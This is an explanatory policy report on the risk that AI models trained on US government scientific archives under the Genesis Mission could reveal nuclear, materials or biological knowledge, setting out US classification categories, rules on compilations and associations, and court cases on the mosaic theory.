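# Sensitive knowledge in AI models trained on government scientific archives

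## Which government science records are going into AI training?

In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI on the records of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Other federal agencies have since joined the programme. Several of the laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and their records go back more than eighty years. Some of the records concern nuclear weapons and are secret. Others cover subjects such as reactors, materials, genetics and particle physics.

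The programme raises a security concern because a model trained only on unclassified records might still reveal nuclear, materials or biological knowledge that the state means to protect. Much of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. How serious the concern is depends partly on what the models are trained on. The public documents describe in detail the records the department intends to use, but contain little about those it has already used.

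### What the archives hold

Government scientific archives include many collections in very different states. The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet *Genesis Mission Data Team* lists experimental results, simulations, operating data from facilities, and records of "product realization", the work of turning a design into a manufactured object.

Plans for particular fields are more concrete. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, published in February 2026, mentions large materials datasets from X-ray and neutron facilities, genomic and other biological data, geochemical and seismic measurements, and decades of operating data on nuclear reactors. It also describes a model that the department will train on more than 30 years of operating data from plants that process radioactive waste. Other records include technical reports, drawings,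 notes and photographs, many of which exist only on paper.

These collections do not all carry the same risk. A model can learn sensitive facts that are written in technical reports. It can also learn from simulation datasets how a material behaves under conditions that nobody has written up.

### Training, fine-tuning and retrieval

A language model is a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers train it by having it predict each next word in a text (strictly, each next token, which may be only part of a word). If the model gave the correct word a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 4.6 when *p* is 1% and about 0.7 when *p* is 50%. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Scientific models learn in much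 the same way from other material, predicting measurements, molecular structures or simulation results.

After training, only the model's weights remain, and they contain no entry for any given report. Most of what a model learns from a document is general, such as vocabulary, typical values and how one quantity depends on another. But sometimes a model stores a passage closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation.

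Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Department of Energy laboratories were doing this well before the Genesis Mission. In 2021 Lee Burke and colleagues, most of them at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, published NukeLM. They took an existing language model, continued its training on 1.5 million abstracts of the department's research, and then fine-tuned it to sort papers by whether they dealt with the nuclear fuel cycle. The extra training on abstracts made the sorting more accurate. NukeLM was far smaller than current models and labelled papers instead of answering questions, so it is a poor guide to their risks.

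Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. A search system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. This matters a great deal for security because the system can check whether a user is allowed to see a particular document, and an administrator who finds a mistake can remove the document. Training, by contrast, mixes the contents of thousands of documents into one set of weights, and anyone allowed to use the model may draw on all of them.

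In November 2025, the Department of Energy asked companies in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) whether they would fine-tune general-purpose models on its data, whether those models should call on separate scientific models as tools, or whether general models would soon improve enough to make fine-tuning unnecessary. It also asked how to "anonymize and desensitize data" so that developers could work with sensitive or proprietary material. By April 2026, its plan included both training and retrieval. In *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the department promises leading commercial models tuned for its own use and for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), its nuclear weapons arm, alongside specialised models built from simulations and experimental data in materials, chemistry, physics and biology. According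 to CDO Magazine, the programme's computing platform will also let users connect commercial models to laboratory datasets through software tools, a form of retrieval.

The distinction between training and retrieval may not last. Dana Grisham, who co-leads the programme's data team, described a design in slides for a laboratory data conference (Grisham, 2026, *DOE Data Days 2026*) in which the platform can store every response it generates, with the model's reasoning and the context supplied to it, for later "model refinement". If engineers refine a model on these stored responses, material the system had only retrieved would end up in the weights.

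### Three routes to a leak

The most familiar danger is that a sensitive document enters the training data because a reviewer cleared it by mistake or nobody reviewed it. The model may then memorise the sensitive passage, and a user may extract it. This is a failure of review, and it would have exposed the document even without AI.

Several reports can also point to something protected when taken together, even though each correctly passed review because it gives nothing away alone. Officials call this the mosaic effect. AI training adds a new form of this risk because it puts the whole collection through a single system. The model might work out from scattered facts something that no training document states, an ability known as out-of-context inference. Reviewing documents one at a time, however carefully, will not catch these combinations.

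Training on good scientific data improves a model's general skill in the science. In a sensitive field, that skill may help someone solve problems even if the data contained no protected facts, either whole or in scattered pieces.

A practical way to tell these apart is by what one would have to remove. If the problem is a missed document, one would remove that document. If it is a combination, one would remove some of the pieces, provided that someone can identify them. If it is general skill, there may be no remedy short of removing much of the field, and the Genesis Mission is meant to increase skill in these fields.

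People close to the programme know about at least some of this. Under data security standards, Grisham's slide lists "Mosaic effects, data aggregation" among the major challenges that the data team must solve, but it gives no method for doing so. Next to this is the question of how access by AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) should differ from access by people. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), writing from outside the programme for the Institute for Law & AI, raised a concern closer to general skill in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*. They argued that tools that speed up beneficial research might also lower barriers to harm, especially in biology. They also pointed out that the government launched the programme before it had finished revising its own rules on high-risk biological research.

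### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest collection of their kind and says they will be used "to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents". A foundation model is a large model that others adapt to many tasks. The order puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of building the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that will connect the data to supercomputers, AI models and automated laboratories.

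Under the order, the platform is to offer secure access to proprietary, federally curated and open datasets, and to synthetic data that the department's computers generate. Within 120 days, by late March 2026, the Secretary had to identify a first set of data and models, including what needed digitising, and plan how to bring in datasets from federally funded research, other agencies, universities and approved companies. Outside collaborators must comply with classification, privacy and export-control requirements, and the Secretary must set procedures for vetting them. Beyond these existing rules, the order has no provision on what separately permissible datasets might reveal when combined on the platform.

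An earlier law, section 50404 of the budget act of July 2025, gave the department $150 million for work on "transformational artificial intelligence models", according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025, Federal Register version) explains that, under this section, a public-private consortium will prepare data from across the laboratories and use it to develop models. The department must then provide those models to the scientific community, partly through cloud services. This makes leakage a much bigger problem than it would be if the models had to stay inside the laboratories.

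The February 2026 list set 26 challenges for the programme, from cheaper nuclear power and fusion to biotechnology, new materials, the electric grid and the nuclear deterrent. FedScoop (2026) reported that the departments of Defense, Health and Human Services, Transportation and the Interior joined the programme in July 2026, along with NASA and the National Science Foundation. NASA (2026) spoke of turning its mission archives into "engines of discovery". The National Institutes of Health began a biomedical branch, described in NIH's *Bio Genesis Mission*, so the biological side of the question no longer concerns only the Department of Energy.

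The Department of Energy signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, according to a release reposted in AI in Higher Ed's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2026). The signatories included the AI developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Partners had committed more than $800 million by July 2026, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the programme's main web page. The agreements alone do not settle how much sensitive data such companies should see.

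After a year, the Genesis Mission is large, but most of its work is at an early stage. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026) announced the first 278 awards from the department's call for proposals on 22 July. Universities lead 168 of these, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) announced a further round in October, which brought the total to 297 and included 12 larger projects worth $159 million together. In one of them, the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold specifically to train models. Most of the awards are small trials of a research method, which the department's March 2026 guidance limited to nine months and $750,000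 each.

### The historic nuclear records

"Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research" bears more directly on protected knowledge than any of the other 26 challenges. The Department of Energy describes an archive covering more than eight decades of "classified scientific experiments and nuclear weapon tests" and unclassified work in nuclear science. Much of it survives only as written notes, printed matter or photographs that nobody has digitised or adequately labelled.

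The proposed remedy is an automated pipeline that would read text, interpret images and drawings, extract information, and convert the records into searchable datasets that scientists can use in simulations, with links to the results of past tests. The department wants a secure central archive for the output, a triage system that takes the most valuable records first, and access controls and quality checks "that function across classification levels". It expects to save fragile records from decay and to cut manual cataloguing by a factor of about ten. The benefits it names include stewardship of the existing weapons, safety, treaty verification and greater transparency.

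The department proposes a single system for classified and unclassified records, with software controlling who can see what. These controls depend on correct labels, and the department acknowledges that many records lack adequate ones, though it is unclear whether it means classification markings or only descriptions of the contents. Linking records also deliberately combines information that might otherwise be combined only by accident, as in the mosaic effect. This is the purpose of linking them in a secure archive with cleared readers, but it becomes a hazard if the unclassified records are later shared with a wider audience with their links intact.

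The plan does not say that this will happen. Its stated aim is to make the records usable "for enhanced security and research by AI tools", which could mean training, retrieval or plain search. The plan contains no commitment to public release and no mention of giving the unclassified portion to outside developers, but its last line refers to groundwork for "broader scientific and security applications of legacy data", which could include either.

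### Open and closed networks

The department has divided the challenges roughly by sensitivity. Its call for proposals, open to universities and companies, covered 17 of the 26. It left out one on buildings and all eight on nuclear security, including the one on historic records. According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), slides from March, the NNSA is handling the security challenges "through a separate mechanism".

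That mechanism suggests the use of closed networks. In December 2025 the NNSA asked industry about developing and running AI in classified settings, including preparing data, training and fine-tuning models, and combining general-purpose models with the NNSA's own data. *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (HigherGov, 2025) summarises the notice, which lists faster weapons development and better monitoring of nuclear proliferation as the goals. A model trained on secrets in this way would itself need protection as a secret, and as long as it stays on a closed network it raises a different problem from unclassified training.

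The open side consists mainly of the research awards and the consortium that the budget act requires. It covers biological data, most of the materials data, reactor operations and waste treatment. The question about unclassified records applies most directly to these plans.

The historic archive falls on both sides of the boundary, as do the challenges on nuclear emergencies and on proliferation, which mix intelligence or other government data with ordinary sensor readings. The two sides also share technology. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes a single platform for "open, restricted, and classified environments", with separate protection for data and models at each level. Grisham describes a federated design, in which each laboratory or programme keeps its own data and controls access to it. This limits the damage from any one breach, but it also means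 that an owner who approves a dataset may not see the others that a model will learn from alongside it.

### What the public record leaves out

The department's plans, fact sheets and award notices name kinds of data but do not list the datasets used to train any Genesis model. They also do not show whether any record from the historic nuclear archive has been used in training, on an open network or a closed one. The firmest statements are about future work: the department will train a model on waste-plant data, and San Diego will build RNA data for training. *Genesis Mission*, an official presentation from May (Myshatyn, 2026), also says that the platform's "intelligence layer" will be trained on the laboratories' datasets.

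Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that monitors Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and opposes much of its weapons work, noted that Livermore leads 10 of the July projects and takes part in 19 more. The group has asked the laboratory to disclose each project's connections to classified or weapons programmes. It expects AI-assisted work to rely increasingly on classified datasets and internal model outputs that are not open to ordinary public review.

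The executive order requires a yearly report to the President on the platform's capabilities, users, partnerships and scientific results, but the report does not have to list the data used for training either. The first report was due on 24 November 2026.

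## What does "unclassified" cover?

The open side of the Genesis Mission relies on unclassified records. An unclassified record contains nothing the government classifies, or at least nothing a reviewer has recognised as classified, but it is not necessarily public or harmless. The Defense Department's training course *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* (2026) explains that unclassified data still needs clearance before public release and may need limits on who receives it.

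The protection a sensitive fact gets varies greatly with its subject. Nuclear information has its own secrecy law. Materials research falls under different rules depending on its use, and most biology is open.

### Two ways to become secret

Presidents have set the rules for most US secrets by executive order since 1940, as Relyea recounted in *Security Classified and Controlled Information* (2008). The current order, Executive Order 13526, was issued in 2009. It governs information marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification. Such information is officially called national security information.

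Information becomes national security information only when an authorised official decides that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a guide written under an earlier order, says that in practice officials also weigh that damage against the benefits of openness, though the order did not require this. It notes that an adversary may gain from technical details or just from learning that something is possible. Basic research generally stays unclassified unless it produces a breakthrough with a direct security application.

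Restricted Data needs no such decision. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Anything that fits this definition is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it or moved it to another category. This doctrine is known as "born secret" or "born classified".

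The doctrine also covers private work. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Quist pointed out that a person without a security clearance could produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. Classification under an executive order, in contrast, applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls.

Congress adopted this broad definition partly because a narrower one was hard to write. The first draft of the 1946 Act, which the 1954 Act replaced, would have left basic nuclear science unrestricted and controlled only the related technical information. Quist reports that the line between the two was hard to draw, and the final 1946 Act controlled both.

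### Born secret in practice

Read literally, the definition covers much of civil nuclear power. It is workable because the government has declassified so much. The 1946 Act allowed declassification only when publication would not adversely affect the "common defense and security", but the 1954 Act relaxed the test, allowing it when publication posed no "undue risk".

Under the Department of Energy's current regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (eCFR, 2018), officials should presume that basic science, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how nuclear material is made are unclassified. They should presume that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material are classified as Restricted Data.

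New information that fits the legal definition counts as classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification rules on it. The director considers how widely known the information is, whether it would help another state or a terrorist group, and what the public would gain from it. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information.

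This is hard to reconcile with the statute. Quist objected to an earlier version of the doubt rule because the Act itself makes information Restricted Data, so officials can only declassify it. He questioned whether the Act lets them declassify information merely because they are in doubt. The regulation also softens the doctrine for privately generated information, which only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify, in writing and with a public notice. A Secretary first did this in June 2001, for information about a laser process for separating isotopes. By Quist's account, the government had taken an unwilling private party to court over Restricted Data only once, when it tried to stop a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979.

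Under the nuclear rules, documents containing Restricted Data never lose their protection automatically, however old they are, whereas national security information can lose it on a set date. A leak doesn't end the protection either. According to the eCFR text, the open literature may contain information that is still classified, and people with access to Restricted Data are forbidden to confirm it. New information in a subject that the department declassified long ago can also become Restricted Data, unless it is already widespread in the open literature.

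If a team assembling training data finds a nuclear report in a library, that does not prove the report is unclassified. An "unclassified" stamp is better evidence, but the regulation has a procedure for correcting documents stamped that way by mistake.

In May 2026, the Department of Energy issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule that would have made the regulation expire after five years unless the Secretary extended it. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after objections, but a companion proposal remains open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the regulation lapsed, the published presumptions and the rule about doubt would no longer apply, but Restricted Data would still exist because the Act defines it.

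Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where they are deployed. The departments of Energy and Defense have jointly moved it out of the Restricted Data category under section 142 of the Act, which lets military staff see it with ordinary military clearances. A similar category covers intelligence about foreign nuclear programmes.

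### Unclassified but controlled

Some unclassified nuclear information was once secret. Between 1955 and 1978 the government declassified a great deal of Restricted Data, partly to encourage commercial nuclear power. Some of it proved more useful to other countries seeking nuclear weapons than officials had expected, and India's nuclear test in 1974 added to the concern. But officials read the Atomic Energy Act as preventing them from making the information secret again.

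In 1981 Congress created a middle category, unclassified controlled nuclear information, by adding section 148 to the Atomic Energy Act. It covers the design of certain nuclear facilities, the security measures that protect them and their materials, and some declassified information about weapons. A 1983 amendment limited it to defence programmes. The Department of Energy can control a piece of information only if it reasonably expects that releasing it would do significant harm by making illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage significantly more likely.

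The early-2000s implementing rules that Quist described exempted documents already widely available to the public, but the department could still control the same information in a different document. A report on a university library's shelves might be open to anyone while an unpublished memo with the same content was controlled.

Officials have disagreed about whether this category should include science. A departmental review that began in 1995 recommended limiting it to physical security and safeguards, and argued that any technical information needing protection should stay classified. Yet Quist counted six major reviews since 1988 that essentially agreed that some unclassified nuclear information needs to be controlled.

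Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is a much wider category that spans the whole government. Agencies previously invented their own labels. According to Relyea, a House subcommittee asked about these labels in 1971 and found 58 different markings, for which agencies often cited no legal authority. Executive Order 13556 of November 2010 put such information under one programme. The programme covers unclassified information that needs protection under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, according to a September notice from ISOO (2026). CUI includes unclassified controlled nuclear information and export-controlled information.

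The order allows an official to label information CUI only if an existing rule calls for its protection. Where Congress and the agencies have written no such rule, as in much of biology, an official cannot apply the label even if the information looks dangerous.

In a March notice, ISOO (2026) barred agency staff from entering classified information or CUI into AI systems connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any other environment that does not meet the required standards. The notice has no separate rule for training a model. It also depends on staff recognising CUI, which is harder with records from before 2010 because they carry older markings or none.

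Export-controlled technical data is information that a person may need a government licence to share with foreigners. Three main sets of rules apply. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, under the Arms Export Control Act, cover data about military equipment. The Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, cover technology with both civil and military uses. The Department of Energy controls help to foreign nuclear programmes under section 57 of the Atomic Energy Act. Showing controlled data to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". These rules generally exempt published information and the results of fundamental research.

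### Materials and the conditions of use

Materials science has no secrecy law of its own, so a record's status depends on what the material is for. A study of a metal alloy might be open, but it may be export-controlled if engineers developed the alloy for a military engine, or Restricted Data if it reveals how a weapon component works.

Whether data on a material is classified can depend on the conditions of measurement. Under the nuclear regulation, the properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys are presumed unclassified at standard temperature and pressure. The properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are presumed classified, because that data is useful mainly for weapons work. One dataset could have a column of each kind, and an archivist could not tell which was which from a general title such as "alloy properties".

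### Why most biology is open

The main policy on open science dates from September 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189. Officials at the time feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, but a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss.

The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The

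products of this research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded work, the funding agency must classify it. Before awarding the money, the agency should consider whether to classify the work. Stanford's guide for its researchers, *Fundamental Research* (2021), adds that the directive was meant to keep such research free of deemed-export restrictions.

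The definition depends on a field's publishing habits, regardless of how hazardous a result might be. The directive also makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a contemporary article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The exception matters a great deal for nuclear science because the Atomic Energy Act is such a statute. Biology has no equivalent, so the presumption of openness is much stronger there.

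An official can still classify a government biological record as national security information. President George W. Bush's 2003 amendments to an earlier order explicitly added weapons of mass destruction to the subjects eligible for classification. But even a dangerous finding is unclassified until an official decides to classify it.

Biological oversight has concentrated instead on which experiments the government will fund. A 2024 policy was due to combine two earlier review systems on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered that it be revised or replaced within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement was approved on 20 July 2026, more than a year after the order and about eight months after the Genesis Mission launched.

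The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. An independent body must review work that might fall under this ban. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) described the main change as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to a judgement about the likely consequences of the research.

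Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is still allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify such an agent in the laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap.

The policy requires institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, and researchers doing reviewed work must plan how they will share their results. But it does not create a protected class of biological data or a procedure for screening an archive. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work remains suspended until they have issued it and set up the new reviews.

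### One report through the categories

Suppose that in 1987 a chemist at a national laboratory wrote a short report on how quickly ordinary steel pipes rust in an office building's heating system. The laboratory now wants to publish the report and add it to a training set.

A classifier first asks whether the report concerns nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material or the use of that material for energy. This report is about office heating, so it concerns none of these. If the pipes had belonged to a civilian power reactor, the Act's broad wording would have covered the report, but the presumption for civilian reactors would favour release.

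For a harder nuclear case, the classifier would consult a classification guide, a detailed list of what is secret in a given subject. If no guide covered the point, the question would have to go to the Office of Classification, which has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance applies and 90 days in all to make a new ruling. Meanwhile, the laboratory would have to protect the report as Secret.

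The classifier then checks whether releasing the report could damage national security in some other way. Releasing a report about rusty office pipes could not, so it is unclassified.

A reviewer must still check the report for other controls. If an appendix shows the pipes running through a building that stores nuclear material for defence work, that plan might be unclassified controlled nuclear information, and the laboratory could remove it and release the rest. If the steel were a special grade for warships, a foreign engineer might need a licence to read the report, even if an American colleague did not. A manufacturer's confidential test results might be protected as commercial secrets. If none of this applies, the laboratory can publish the report, although separate rules on compilations may still affect a collection that includes it.

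Suppose the chemist also recorded which harmless bacteria grew in the pipes. The general test for national security information applies to those pages too, but biology has no counterpart to the Restricted Data definition or its guides. The 2026 policy would not help the reviewer either, because it covers proposed and ongoing research, and this experiment ended in 1987.

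## When do unclassified facts add up to a secret?

The 1987 report on rusty pipes could pass every check and still belong to a collection that the government may classify. US rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that no single item reveals. The rules are short, and specialists have disagreed since the 1950s about when, or whether, officials should use them.

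### The general rule

For national security information, section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009) lets an official classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not reveal and that meets the order's standards for classification. The Department of Energy's nuclear regulation still cited the order as an authority in July 2026, according to eCFR.

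Under those standards, the official must expect damage to national security and be able to identify or describe it, and the subject must be on a list that includes scientific matters relating to national security. Significant doubt about the need for secrecy rules out classification, as it does for new nuclear information. An official therefore has to know what a collection reveals before classifying it, and cannot rely on a general fear that a clever reader might find something in a large archive.

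The government may be unable to protect individual facts if it discovers only after releasing them that they are sensitive in combination. Once it has declassified and released information, it can make that information secret again only if the agency head approves the change in writing for each document and the government can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Such recovery is hard for a report that many libraries hold and close to impossible for a file that people have downloaded.

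### The nuclear rule

The Department of Energy's rule for Restricted Data distinguishes associations from compilations. Under eCFR's *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI*, an association exists when two or more different unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, make a classified statement. A compilation is a large number of often similar pieces of information whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value to justify classification.

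Visitor logs are a simple example of association. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, discussed them in *Classification of Associations of Information*, a chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. A scientist's specialty and the existence of a secret facility may both be public knowledge, but a record of the scientist's visit could reveal what work is done there. During the Manhattan Project, such visitors often travelled under assumed names.

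A trained classifier who finds a sensitive association may classify the document. To classify a compilation, the classifier needs a classification guide that covers it. Without one, only the director of the department's Office of Classification may decide whether to classify it, at least for Restricted Data. An earlier version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification by association or compilation*, let ordinary classifiers make that decision if they thought the completeness of the information added value.

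Associations and compilations are also marked differently. When a document is marked paragraph by paragraph, every paragraph that contributes to an association gets the classification of the combined statement. A document classified as a compilation never has paragraph markings, because the sensitivity comes from the document as a whole. A team preparing training data can break an association by removing one of the facts, but a compilation has no particular paragraph to remove.

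The department also limits how far classifiers can apply the idea of association. Under eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, the mere presence of a material at a named department site is presumed to be unclassified. Officials may not use classification to withhold information that bears solely on public health or worker safety. Quist warned that raw environmental measurements might link a material to a secret use, so a reviewer may still have to examine patterns in the data even though each measurement is harmless on its own.

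### A worked example

Suppose that a laboratory's staff are planning a surprise party for their director, and that the date of the party counts as national security information. The canteen's order book shows a cake for 200 people due on a Wednesday in June 2026, so the party could be on the 3rd, 10th, 17th or 24th. The building schedule shows a booking for the main hall on an unspecified day in the working week that starts on Monday 8 June, which leaves five possible dates. Neither record gives the date, but a reader who has both and guesses that they concern the same event can work out that the party is on Wednesday 10 June.

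A file containing both records reveals an additional relationship, because it connects the cake to the hall. We have supposed that this relationship meets the standards for classification. Neither record reveals it alone, so an official may classify the file. If the order book had read "director's party, 10 June", section 1.7(e) would not apply, because the order book would reveal the secret by itself. An official should then have classified the order book.

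Under the nuclear rule this would be an association, because it joins two different facts. A compilation would be more like a year of canteen receipts. One receipt shows what one person had for lunch, but the full set gives a good estimate of how many people work in the building each day. The point where the receipts become a secret is much harder to identify, because nine-tenths of them, and maybe even half, would give nearly the same estimate as all of them.

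### Quist's objection

Quist (1991) argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that officials should not classify most compilations. If every item is truly unclassified, an adversary can compile the same items. Classifying the government's copy then costs money without keeping the secret, and it makes people take classification less seriously.

Quist based this argument on what the department called the keystone principle, which forbids officials to divide classified nuclear information so that every part is unclassified. If someone cuts a secret photograph into jigsaw pieces, at least one important piece has to stay secret, or anyone could reassemble the picture. So if none of the pieces is secret, the picture cannot be secret either. Quist concluded that when a compilation of unclassified items does reveal a secret, someone has misclassified one of the items and should correct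 the mistake.

In the party example, Quist would classify the hall booking or the cake order, not the file. This works if someone notices the connection before officials release either record. The keystone principle explains what officials should have done, but it is little help once they have released every piece.

Quist also argued that releasing an unclassified item does no harm, so each item has a damage score of 0, and the total for any number of items is still 0. However, damage need not add up this way. The order book and the hall schedule are each harmless alone, but together they reveal the date.

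Quist noticed one exception, which arises if officials weigh risks against benefits. Suppose ten reports each carry a risk of 2 and all provide the same benefit, worth 3. Each report looks worth releasing on its own, but releasing all ten carries a risk of 20 for a benefit of still only 3. The example fits a scientific archive quite well, because many of its reports say similar things.

Quist proposed that a compilation should be unclassified if all its items are unclassified, including what their context reveals, and the compiler has added no substantive information. An alphabetical directory made from an unsorted list of names meets this test, since a clerk could produce it, but a technical handbook does not, because an expert has chosen which values to trust. Officials should examine what the expert added, and how it connects with the rest, just as they would examine any other information.

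Quist considered an exception for compilations that take great effort to produce, since secrecy would at least force an adversary to repeat the work. A later version of the report, FAS's *Classification of Compilations of Information*, mentions 15 person-years of work as a possible threshold, borrowed from a Manhattan Project guideline on declassification. Quist rejected the exception because collecting public items requires labour but no scientific expertise. Copyright and trade secret law, which Quist used as comparisons, mostly do not reward such labour either. The case for an exception based on effort is even weaker now that AI software can do much of the collecting.

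Other specialists disagreed with Quist, and official guidance was inconsistent. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, told a contractor to protect a file of Secret documents as Top Secret if someone could combine them to work out Top Secret information. In 1958 it stated flatly that a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, generally agreed with the 1958 position but allowed exceptions, for instance if a collection's completeness was itself classified.

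The Defense Department was more willing to classify compilations. In 1956, a committee it had set up called this an "attempt to do the impossible", but the practice continued. FAS later reported that the Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations. Quist suspected that the military habit of marking each paragraph separately was partly to blame, because a reviewer who judges paragraphs in isolation can miss the links between them. A team that clears a dataset file by file can miss links between files in the same way.

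Guidance that relied on completeness was also hard to apply. Quist cited a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo was unclassified but the locations of all 500 were classified. Nobody could say how to classify a list of 23 silos, or of 499. If a guide refers only to a "substantially complete" list, the classifier has to decide how many silos that means, and Quist pointed out that ordinary classifiers have no authority to decide that.

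The current nuclear rule nevertheless accepts completeness as a reason for classifying a compilation. It also allows a large collection of classified items to receive a higher classification than any single item in it. Quist thought this was sound in theory. In his illustration, a Confidential item has a damage score of 1 and a Secret item a score of 100, so 100 different Confidential items equal one Secret item. But a person cleared only for Confidential information could read one report with 60 items and another with 50 others, and would then have the equivalent of a Secret item without breaking any rule. A platform that searches across many classified reports would make such cases common.

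### The mosaic argument in court

Most disputes over the mosaic effect have reached the courts through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) distinguishes the idea as a statement of fact, which is uncontroversial, from the government's use of it as a reason to withhold information, which is controversial.

The leading early case is *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980), decided by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. Morton Halperin, a former national security official, had asked for the legal bills and fee agreements of private lawyers who worked for the CIA. The court let the agency withhold them, comparing intelligence work to a jigsaw puzzle, in which a piece of no obvious importance may help someone fit other pieces together. According to the Department of Justice, a court later applied the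 same reasoning to lists of drugs dispensed by the physician's office for Congress. The lists named no patients, but a reader who already knew a little about a member's health might have worked out who a drug was for.

The Supreme Court considered this idea in *CIA v. Sims* in 1985. The requesters wanted the names of researchers and institutions involved in MKUltra, a CIA programme of experiments on controlling human behaviour. The court allowed the agency to withhold both. Even a seemingly harmless institution's name could help an observer identify a researcher whom the agency was entitled to protect as an intelligence source.

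Both cases show that judges accept the reasoning, but they involved laws that specifically protect intelligence sources and methods, so they do not make an archive of metallurgy reports secret. Two cases about lists of military research reports are more relevant. Some of the reports were secret, but their titles were not, and the Defense Department classified the lists because they might reveal research trends. In 1976 a district court ordered the department to release all the unclassified entries. In 1987 an appeals court accepted that such a list could be classified, but sent the case back partly to find out how many of the entries were already in a catalogue in public libraries.

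Quist's point about adversaries making their own compilations came up in a 1982 case. A reporter had asked for readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. Under Army regulations, a single unit's rating was unclassified, and the trial judge noted that different people could request the ratings one at a time. The appeals court sided with the Army, which said it would have noticed such an attempt and refused. FAS adds that the Army had since changed its regulation to classify single ratings too, which is the remedy Quist recommended.

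### Pozen's critique

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of the mosaic theory in 2005. In the abstract, reproduced in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, he calls the theory "essentially valid" but argues that agencies had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable and open to abuse and overbreadth. Agencies had used the theory more aggressively since 11 September 2001, and Pozen wanted judges to examine their claims more closely.

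In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of its parts*, Pozen explained why these claims are hard to rebut. The government argues that an unknown adversary might combine a fact with other unknown facts in an unpredictable way. A requester cannot show that this will never happen, and the government could make the same argument about almost any fact. Pozen's main example was a decision that let the government close a whole class of deportation hearings without showing what was sensitive in each one.

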